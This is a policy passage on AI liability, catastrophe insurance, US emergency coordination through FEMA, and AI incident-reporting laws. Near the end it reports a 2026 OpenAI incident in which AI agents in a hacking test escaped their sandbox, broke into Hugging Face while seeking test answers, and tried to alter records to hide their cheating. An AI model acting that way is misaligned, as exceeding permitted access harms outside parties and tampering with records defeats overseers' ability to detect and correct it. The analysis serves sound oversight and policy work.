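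Other proposals differ mainly in what a victim would have to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state law that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to show negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability, and would give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. A second bill from the institute treats the developer as the manufacturer of a product. Courts would decide whether a model was defective based on its human controls, security and testing before release.

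Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal by U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could sue an AI developer more easily than they can now, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill also in Congress, covers both developers and the businesses that deploy their models. A Senate discussion draft from March would give both groups a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

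To decide whether a developer was negligent or its product defective, a court must know what a careful developer would have done, and AI development has few settled standards. Strict liability avoids this question and gives developers a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about. However, a developer that took every precaution pays as much for the same harm as one that took none, although a good insurer would have charged the careful developer a lower premium.

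Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes the opposite approach. As VentureBeat (2025) describes it, developers would be shielded from lawsuits if they published information about how they train their models and what the models are meant to do. Disclosure has the advantage over lawsuits of reaching everyone before an accident. But a developer that can't be sued has no liability to insure, so the shield would remove the insurer's reason to inspect.

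### Proving what caused the harm

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the model caused their loss. A developer might publish a model's weights, another company might retrain the model, and a criminal might use the result to break into the computers of a hospital that had put off a software fix for months. All four would have contributed to the harm, and the criminal could perhaps have done the same with a different model. Each party's insurer would have good reason to blame the others, and the patients could wait years for compensation.

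The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, recommends joint and several liability, which also appears in the Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares. Victims would be paid sooner, but the richest party, usually the developer, would be the first target in nearly every case. The bill makes an exception when someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers who publish their models' weights would surely dispute what counts as unforeseeable, since people retrain such models all the time.

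Trout's exclusive liability is simpler, because only the developer can owe damages. It weakens everyone else's incentive to be careful, but Trout cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that users' role shrinks as models become more autonomous. This argument is persuasive for an agent that does damage on its own, but less so for the retrained model, because the original developer can't see what people do with their copies.

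None of these rules helps if nobody can tell which model the criminal used, which can happen if they run a private copy that the developer can't monitor.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Sceptics doubt that insurers can price the risks of frontier AI, because cyber insurance is still immature after two decades. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) agree that the lack of past losses is the main difficulty. They propose copying the Treasury's annual exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack.

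Taking part in that exercise has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and more than 700 companies may have done so that year. A comparable exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had 57 underwriting firms in 2023. The entire terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. For AI, the Treasury might describe a model that disables payment networks for a week and ask every insurer what it would owe. Insurers could answer reasonably well, because a week without payments costs a shop about the same whatever caused it. They might also discover that, under some existing policies, they would owe money for an AI disaster that nobody had considered when setting the price.

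Such an exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. One of the Treasury's scenarios, an attack on nuclear plants, had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. If an AI disaster of that size has a 1 in 100 chance each year, the expected annual loss is $2.4 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $24 million. More scenarios won't narrow that range. Trout expects insurers to model the causes of AI accidents, as nuclear insurers do for reactors, but unlike AI systems, reactors are made of parts with known failure rates.

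A premium can be useful without being accurate, which is the best answer to the sceptics. If an insurer can tell which of two developers is more careful and charges that one less, both have a reason to improve, even if both prices are wrong by a factor of five. The NRC uses its risk assessments in much the same way when it compares a plant before and after a proposed change. The general level of prices still matters, because a price five times too high could stop useful work and one five times too low would leave the insurer unable to pay.

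Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in autumn 2001, yet the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving. This is encouraging, but insurers built that market with federal backing, and no attack has yet tested their prices.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because an AI system fails. It should expect to pay about $100 million a year. But if half the businesses use the same model and a bad update breaks it everywhere, the insurer gets 5,000 claims in a week and owes $5 billion.

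An insurer can limit how many customers it covers who use the same AI model, just as it can limit how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. This is difficult when a few developers supply most of the market. Exclusive liability, where only the developer is liable to third parties, would help more because all third-party claims would fall on one policy with a known limit. Insurers would no longer have to guess how many of their other customers might be sued over the same failure. Businesses would still need their own cover for losses above that limit.

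Insurers could also pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. Carpenter and colleagues note that some writers favour these for AI. Financial markets could easily absorb a $5 billion loss. But investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster could sharply reduce the value of technology shares those investors own, so they would probably demand a higher return.

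### Losses that no policy can cover

A $200 billion policy would be 400 times the private insurance on a large reactor site, but it would still leave $800 billion of the trillion-dollar disaster uncovered. An industry pool like the one for reactors would help only somewhat, because five developers with $100 billion each in assets could contribute at most $500 billion. If the disaster turned the public against AI, those assets would also shrink just when the developers had to pay.

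The remaining source of payment is the government, whose terrorism insurance scheme could already cover some AI-assisted attacks if the Treasury secretary certified them. It would not cover damage done by a model that nobody was directing, because the law applies only to acts a person commits to coerce the public or the government.

A wider backstop could create moral hazard, but how much depends on where it starts. If the government paid everything above $20 billion, the developer's expected liability would fall from $1 billion to $200 million a year, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. A backstop that started at $200 billion would barely change that incentive, because the developer could never have paid losses above that level anyway. The government might well help the victims of such a disaster even without a formal promise, so the stronger case is for making the promise openly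 and charging for it. The terrorism scheme charges nothing in advance, but there is more reason to charge an AI developer, because it controls far more of the danger than the owner of an office tower does.

In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes such a charge. Developers would have to pay the government a risk-based fee to cover losses that private insurers can't. For the last $800 billion in the example, the fee would be $8 billion a year. Together with a $2 billion private premium, this would make the developer pay for the full $10 billion of expected harm. The fee would deter risk-taking even if the government could never pay the claims, so it is closer to a tax on risk than to ordinary insurance. Trout would have the government spend the money on safety research.

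The fee is hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. If the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $800 million. At 10%, it would be $80 billion, most of what the developer owns. The scoring method can discourage experts from lying, but their estimate could still be wrong because none of them has seen such a disaster.

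Some AI disasters would leave nobody able to sue or to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking such a disaster.

In the example, ordinary liability fails to cover $900 billion of the possible harm, or $9 billion a year in expectation. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 30% chance each year of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage and reveals the danger. A court could then award $30 billion in punitive damages, which the developer could afford to pay. The expected penalty would be 30% of $30 billion, or $9 billion a year, which matches the harm that ordinary liability leaves out. Nobody has to estimate the risk until after an accident,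 and the accident itself provides some evidence.

Punitive damages of this kind face serious legal obstacles. An award of $30 billion for $10 million of damage is a ratio of 3,000 to 1, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil wants to drop. Congress could avoid some of these problems by writing the charge into law as a civil penalty.

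Weil's method also depends on a near miss happening before any catastrophe, and the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself. When there is a near miss, the developer will often be the first to know, and the prospect of paying $30 billion in damages is a strong reason to hide it. Near-miss damages would therefore work only if developers had a duty to report accidents and inspectors could find the ones they hid.

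## How emergency response is coordinated

During an accident, fire crews, hospitals, utilities and several levels of government have to act together, although most of them don't normally answer to one another. In the United States, FEMA is responsible for coordinating them, even though it has command over almost none of them.

### From a local flood to a federal disaster

Suppose a river floods several towns in a state. Local fire crews and police start the rescues, and the county's emergency manager opens an operations centre and asks neighbouring counties for boats. If that isn't enough, the governor declares a state emergency and sends in the National Guard. The governor can also borrow crews from other states under a compact that every state has joined.

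Federal aid normally requires a request from the governor. Teams from FEMA, the state and the towns first survey the damage together. The governor then has to state, usually within 30 days, that the disaster is beyond what the state and its local governments can handle. The Stafford Act, the 1988 law that governs federal disaster aid, sets this test. As Michigan Public (2026) explains, FEMA then advises the president, who decides.

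FEMA's advice to the president on whether to approve aid depends heavily on the cost of the damage per resident. For repairs to public property, the threshold is $1.94 per resident, according to the *FEMA Review Council Report* by the advocacy group Texas Appleseed. If a flood did $12 million of damage to roads, schools and water plants in a state of 5 million people, the cost would be $2.40 per resident, and FEMA would probably recommend aid. The president can reject that recommendation, or approve aid for a disaster below the threshold. The president can also act before a damage survey is finished when a hurricane is approaching or the damage is obviously enormous.

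After the declaration, a federal coordinating officer opens a joint office with the state. Suppose a flooded hospital needs a large generator and the state has none to spare. The state sends a request to this office, and FEMA issues a "mission assignment", an order to another federal agency to do a particular job, usually at FEMA's expense. FEMA might assign the Army Corps of Engineers to install the generator, but the Corps's own managers would direct the crew.

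Most of the money goes to recovery. Households can get grants for temporary housing and repairs, capped at a little over $40,000 for each kind of aid. For public property, FEMA would normally pay 75% of the cost, or $9 million of the $12 million, and the president can raise that share after an exceptionally expensive disaster. The towns generally have to document each damaged site, spend the money first and then wait for reimbursement, which can take years. FEMA still had 1,079 open disaster declarations on 2 June 2026, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026).

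### One commander at the scene

At the scene, American responders use the incident command system, which grew out of the wildfires in southern California in autumn 1970. The fires killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Crews from different departments had incompatible radios and used the same words for different things. A "tanker" might be a truck that carried water or an aircraft that dropped it. Some supervisors had far too many people reporting to them, and nobody had settled who was in charge of whom.

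California's fire agencies and the US Forest Service spent the 1970s designing a remedy. Under their system, each incident has one commander, and everyone else reports to one supervisor. The commander's staff divides into operations, planning, logistics and finance, and everyone uses the same job titles and plain words on the radio. For each shift, the commander approves a written plan with a few objectives.

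The structure expands with the incident. A supervisor should manage between three and seven people, ideally about five. If each manages five, a commander with one layer of supervisors can direct 25 responders, and two more layers raise the number to 625. A car crash may need only a commander, who does all the planning. If the crash turns out to involve a leaking chemical truck, the commander can add a planning chief and a logistics chief without reorganising the people already at work.

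When several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, such as a ship fire in a city's harbour, their leaders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives, though each still directs its own staff. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security made the system a national standard, and local governments have to adopt it to receive federal preparedness grants.

The system works best in the kind of emergency it was developed for. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied its use in a series of disasters and found that it did well when the responders already knew one another and the tasks were familiar. It did less well when many volunteers and improvised groups turned up, as is common in large disasters. Roberts cites a count of 1,607 organisations in the response to the World Trade Center attack, including 1,196 non-profits and 149 private firms, and most of the organisations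 had no legal duty to obey anyone.

### Why FEMA doesn't take command

FEMA could not simply put itself at the top of this structure, because police and fire chiefs work for towns and counties, governors control the National Guard in most disasters, and each federal department has its own statutes and secretary. FEMA influences them mainly through money, mission assignments and plans they have agreed to beforehand. It is also small for the job. In 2024 it sent out a record 13,500 employees for Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck less than two weeks apart. GAO reports that only 4% of FEMA's field workforce was still available that November.

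Roberts argues that coordination works better than command, because responders who trust one another and share goals can adapt faster than a hierarchy can. The World Trade Center response supports this, since many participants had worked together for years. But a coordinator needs capable organisations to coordinate. If a hurricane has flooded the police stations and cut the phone lines, there may be nobody left to ask FEMA for help.

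### Planning for a reactor accident

American nuclear plants have the best-developed emergency arrangements for an industrial hazard. These date from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where confusion about the danger led Pennsylvania's governor to advise pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but an estimated 144,000 left. That December, President Carter gave FEMA the lead in emergency planning outside the plants, and in 1980 the NRC made emergency plans a condition of a reactor's licence.

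| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Stop the accident and estimate any release | Plant operator, with NRC oversight |
| Warn state and local officials | Plant operator, within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency |
| Recommend evacuation or sheltering | Plant operator |
| Order evacuation or sheltering | State and local officials |
| Review state and local plans | FEMA, which reports to the NRC |
| Decide whether the plant may keep running | NRC |

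Detailed evacuation plans cover a zone of about 10 miles around each nuclear plant. A second zone, out to about 50 miles, is for keeping contaminated food and milk off the market. Operators rate an emergency at one of four levels, and each level triggers set actions, so a county official can tell when to open a shelter without understanding the reactor.

A nuclear plant and the surrounding governments rehearse an accident together at least every two years. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff diagnose the simulated accident, while FEMA evaluators watch the county operations centres, the shelters and sometimes the bus drivers who would collect schoolchildren. If the NRC finds the preparations inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, it has to consider shutting the reactor down. The operator therefore has a strong reason to help the county buy sirens and train staff. The industry's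 fees pay for FEMA's reviews.

Federal agencies still have no command over a county. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and refused to take part in the planning. The state supported the county. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that it could approve a plan written by the plant's owner alone, and it licensed Shoreham for full power in 1989. By then the owner had agreed to hand the plant to the state for closure. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

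Exercises can also lead agencies to prepare for the wrong things. In 2003 a consultancy run by James Lee Witt, a former FEMA director, reviewed the emergency plans around the Indian Point nuclear plant north of New York City. It concluded that the plans were designed more to satisfy regulations than to protect people from radiation. FEMA approved the plans about six months later. Participants usually know the date of an exercise in advance, so a good result is better evidence that officials know their roles than that they could reach their posts without warning, at night or in bad weather.

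US evacuation plans cover the 10 miles around a nuclear plant, and no American plant has had a release large enough to test that zone. After the Fukushima meltdowns, the US government advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles away. But moving people farther is not always safer. Dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima died during or soon after hurried evacuations, while radiation killed almost nobody. The main benefit of planning may be that officials decide beforehand whom to move first and how. They can do this because a reactor's location is fixed, but a plan for AI accidents could not rely on a known location.

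### From Hurricane Andrew to Hurricane Katrina

FEMA's record shows how much coordination depends on how well the coordinating agency itself functions. Its response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 was so slow that President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops to Florida and put the transportation secretary in charge. Investigators mostly blamed FEMA's national security division, according to Roberts. FEMA had built an advanced information system, but its political leaders refused to let the disaster staff use it, even when applications for aid overwhelmed the agency in 1989.

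Witt, who became director in 1993, shrank that division and concentrated on natural disasters. Congress let FEMA position supplies before a storm arrived. During the Midwest floods in the summer of 1993, FEMA staff used communications vehicles that had been off limits to them. Every major newspaper editorial that mentioned FEMA between 1995 and 2002 was positive or neutral, while nearly all earlier ones had been negative. Editorials measure reputation more than performance, and the 1990s brought no disaster on Katrina's scale. But state emergency managers, who dealt with FEMA directly, also praised the change.

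In 2003 FEMA moved into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose first priority was preventing terrorism. By 2005 it had 2,500 full-time employees, and between 15% and 20% of its posts were vacant. When Congress approved $62 billion for relief after Hurricane Katrina, FEMA had only about 50 people to handle purchasing.

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Levees failed, and water covered about 80% of New Orleans. Three official inquiries reported the following year, and all found failures at every level of government. The House committee's *A Failure of Initiative* criticised local and state leaders for the late evacuation of New Orleans. The mayor ordered a mandatory evacuation only on the day before landfall, although forecasters had given more than two days' warning. Tens of thousands stayed behind, many of them without cars.

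The White House's review found a design flaw in the system, which had federal agencies wait for states to request specific help. Officials in Louisiana had lost their communications and often didn't know what they needed. Waiting for requests keeps Washington from overriding a working local government, but it also delayed help after local government had broken down.

The Senate committee's *A Nation Still Unprepared* focused on ignored warnings. In July 2004 FEMA had paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a simulated storm flooded New Orleans, but planners hadn't finished the resulting plans when the real storm came. The only FEMA employee in the city saw a levee breach from a helicopter on the day of landfall and reported it, but that evening the department's operations centre in Washington was still reporting that the levees appeared to be intact.

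FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security, which many people blamed for its poor response to Hurricane Katrina, probably contributed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Coast Guard joined the same department in the same year and rescued more than 33,000 people after the storm. The Coast Guard had kept its own commanders, aircraft and crews, while FEMA had lost experienced staff and part of its preparedness work.

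### The 2006 reform and Hurricane Sandy

The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA and build a stronger agency within Homeland Security. Congress kept FEMA's name and passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. According to GAO, the Act requires the administrator to know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. It bars the secretary of homeland security from diverting FEMA's assets for long or substantially reducing the agency's ability to do its job. The Act also created a surge force of volunteers from other federal agencies and allowed FEMA to send life-saving help without waiting for a state's specific request.

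Hurricane Sandy tested these changes in October 2012. President Obama signed emergency declarations for several states before the storm came ashore, and major disaster declarations for New York and New Jersey within a day of landfall. FEMA already had staff and supplies in the region. The surge force deployed more than 1,000 people in its first activation. The response was clearly faster than the one to Katrina, though many people in New York's public housing went without power and heat for two weeks or more.

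Sandy was also an easier test because it left the state governments of New York and New Jersey working, and both states were large and relatively rich. Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, was a test much closer to Katrina. It cut off power and most communications across the island, weeks after Hurricane Harvey had drawn FEMA's staff to Texas. When deployments peaked that season, 54% of FEMA's staff in the field were in jobs they were not fully qualified for. A later study for Puerto Rico's government estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths. The 2006 law let FEMA move earlier but did not give it enough trained people to handle several disasters at once.

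### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump suggested "getting rid" of FEMA. Cameron Hamilton, its temporary head, told a House hearing that abolishing it would not be in the public's interest and lost the job the next day (Associated Press, *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions*, 2026). David Richardson, who led FEMA later that year, worked to eliminate it but now says the administration has given up the idea (Hersher, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, 2026). FEMA had only acting heads for more than 18 months, until the Senate confirmed Hamilton as administrator in August 2026. The 2006 law's requirements for a confirmed administrator therefore had little effect during that time.

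The staff cuts went ahead, and FEMA's workforce fell by 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). Losses were heaviest among senior executives. GAO found that 58 of them, out of fewer than 100, left in about a year, compared with a typical 13 a year. From October 2025 to mid-May 2026, FEMA hired 134 people and lost 2,545. It expected 240 surge volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 the year before, because the agencies that lend them had also cut staff.

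GAO found no sign that anyone had checked whether FEMA could still do its job after the cuts. FEMA withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 and had not replaced it. Unions, non-profits and local governments sued in January 2026, arguing that the department had broken the 2006 ban on substantially reducing FEMA's capability. FEMA has since resumed some hiring, and a spokesperson told Inside Climate News that it was ready for the season (*FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*). The 2025 hurricane season offers little reassurance, since no hurricane hit the US mainland.

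Declarations have also slowed, with the average wait for approval rising from less than two weeks in the 1990s to more than a month now, according to an Associated Press analysis cited by The Fulcrum. In July 2026 Trump refused aid to four states with Democratic governors, although Frank reports that they had met the federal requirements. Political favouritism would not be new. Roberts cites economists who found that politically important states got more declarations in the 1990s. The Stafford Act leaves the decision to the president, so a governor who meets every criterion still has no right to the money.

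Trump appointed a FEMA Review Council in 2025 to redesign the agency. A leaked draft of its report proposed halving the staff and renaming the agency, but the final version of May 2026 included neither proposal (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the council would raise the threshold for aid and replace most reimbursements for public damage with a lump sum paid in advance. States that prepare well would pay a smaller share of the costs. The administration could raise the threshold by itself, but most of the changes to grants would probably need legislation.

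A House bill would go further on the agency's status by taking FEMA out of Homeland Security (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A committee approved it in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November Hamilton told a House panel that FEMA needed lasting reform but gave no details (News From The States, 2026, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*).

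### How much to leave to the states

The proposed threshold is $2.99 per resident, up from $1.94. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* cites the council's analysis that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen short of it. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reports a progressive group's estimate that there would be about 16 fewer declarations a year and that $1.5 billion in costs would shift away from the federal government. The excluded disasters would be the cheaper ones, so they would account for much less than 29% of the federal money.

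The increase is less radical than it looks. FEMA set the figure at $1 in 1986 and did not adjust it for inflation until 1999. With a full adjustment, it would now be close to $3. According to E&E News' *Trump gets his chance to upend FEMA*, FEMA's heads under Obama and in Trump's first term also wanted stricter criteria, but state officials and members of Congress blocked them. The council argues that easy aid discourages states from preparing. This moral hazard argument is strongest for small, frequent disasters that a state can expect and budget for.

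In the flood described above, the state would lose all of its $9 million in federal aid for public repairs, because $2.40 per resident falls below the new threshold. A state can afford to lose $1.80 per resident, but the flooded towns may not be able to cover the loss unless the state passes money on to them. The National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) warns that small and rural places would find it harder to qualify. In a state of 30 million people, the new threshold would be about $90 million, so a flood that did $80 million of damage in one poor county could fall short. FEMA can take such concentrated damage into account, but the president does not have to.

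The council would calculate the lump sum from measurements such as wind speed or rainfall and from the number of people affected. Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* says the money would reach states within 30 days. Towns would no longer wait years for reimbursement. But a formula can pay too much or too little, as E&E News' *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* points out. Helene had weakened to a tropical storm by the time it reached western North Carolina, but its rain did enormous damage there. A formula that relied on wind speed would have paid the region very little.

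The case against shifting duties to the states is strongest for the largest disasters. Nearly every state has to balance its operating budget, so states can't borrow as easily as the federal government to pay for a catastrophe. If a storm did $4 billion of public damage in a state that collects $20 billion a year, the state and its towns would have to pay $1 billion at the present federal share of 75%. At a federal share of 50%, they would have to pay $2 billion, a tenth of the state's annual revenue, just as businesses closed and tax receipts fell.

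It is also cheaper for states to share trained people. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5% chance at any moment of needing 1,000 disaster specialists. If every state kept its own, the country would employ 50,000, most of them idle. If disasters struck independently, a national pool of 6,000 would be enough about 99% of the time. Disasters aren't independent, as Helene and Milton showed, so the pool would have to be larger, but still far below 50,000. States can share crews through their compact without FEMA, but no state has to send any, and the neighbours of a state that needs help may be keeping their crews at home for the same storm.

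## Incident reporting and emergency plans for AI

A nuclear plant operator must warn state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and those officials have already rehearsed their response. No comparable arrangements exist for AI. The table shows how five steps of an AI emergency would proceed under the law in California, where several of the largest developers are based.

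| Step | Who has a duty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, as far as its own published safety plan requires | The developer, or a victim that notices something wrong |
| Report | The developer, if the event meets the legal definition | Anyone, voluntarily |
| Assessment | The state's emergency office, which must review developers' reports | Mainly the developer, which holds the records |
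| Containment | The developer, again under its own plan | The developer, the victim, and cloud companies whose computers the model uses |
| Recovery | Nobody in particular | Each victim, for its own systems |

Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements.

### Who knew what at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

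OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the first warnings came weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and trade messages with other agents on an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed an internal service, the security team found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The team fixed the vulnerability, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling that response didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

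By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's main systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, saying it had gone to the police but didn't know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the sequence). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators connected its models to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one last version of the model that had been overlooked.

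OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what was going on. Better alarms would have helped only partly, because the alarms on 27 June and 5 July worked, but the people who saw one warning didn't know about the others. FEMA had the same problem with the levee breach in New Orleans during Katrina.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards or how well it had responded. Their work helps explain why the agents acted as they did, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the company handled its warnings properly. California's attorney general has opened an investigation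 that might establish this.

### Why California required no report

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. Three of the four kinds it lists involve harm that has already happened: death or injury from loss of control of a model, death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property damage). The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

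The break-in injured nobody, and nobody has suggested that it did $1 billion of damage. The fourth category is harder to rule out. The law excludes deception only when an evaluation was designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing for hacking, and its report says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. A lawyer could argue that this was reportable. Cal OES evidently disagreed, perhaps because it saw no materially higher risk of catastrophe.

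Other governments have set different rules. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) but sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California does (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The deadlines are in a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare these rules with China's in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

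| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Cal OES; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
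| EU, AI Act and code | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal law | No AI-specific duty | None | None, though developers can tell the Commerce Department's AI testing centre voluntarily | None |

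For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California.

In July, the definition of a reportable incident mattered more than the deadline. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU's and 4 August under California's. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before all three deadlines. If a lower threshold had covered any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model, and OpenAI had reported the May sighting within 72 hours, the state could have known of it roughly six weeks before the break-in. This assumes that the team in May would have recognised what it saw as reportable.

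The European code comes closest to such a threshold, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody gets hurt. But the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and it isn't clear whether it would cover an internal prototype like the one that did most of the hacking.

A low threshold also has a drawback, because it could require thousands of reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its records after the OpenAI incident. If one in 100,000 of those transcripts had contained something reportable, the company would have owed the state about 4,800 reports. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A sensible compromise might be to require developers to promptly report escapes from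 a test environment and attacks on outsiders, and to submit a periodic count of all smaller incidents.

Political support for stronger rules has grown. OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

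### What an emergency office can do with a report

A report under SB 53 has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES must review it and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

Cal OES could help most by warning people. Its cybersecurity centre runs the reporting portal and helps local governments join a national network for sharing threat information, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If a report named a flaw in widely used software, Cal OES could alert hospitals and water utilities that run the same software. OpenAI gave a similar warning on 6 July, when it told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw that had given OpenAI's agents administrator-level control.

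SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a developer's records, inspect its computers or order it to suspend a model. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only in court. The state can send an aircraft to see how big a wildfire is after a county reports it, but it has to rely on a developer's own description of an AI incident. The governor could declare a state of emergency and gain much wider powers, but no governor has tried to use them on an AI developer.

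The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must weigh trade secrets and security before sharing one. From 1 January 2027, the agency must publish an anonymised summary every year. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary may contain little.

SB 53 has another channel that could give earlier warning, because it doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But a company can only summarise what its managers know, and in early July OpenAI's managers had not connected the separate pieces of evidence.

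New York's office will be better placed in some respects. It can write rules, so it may be able to clarify what counts as an incident, and fees on developers will fund it. Developers will have to report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office opened registration in November, and the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). But the office's parent department regulates banks and insurers and has little to do with disaster response, so the office would have to hand an emergency to someone else.

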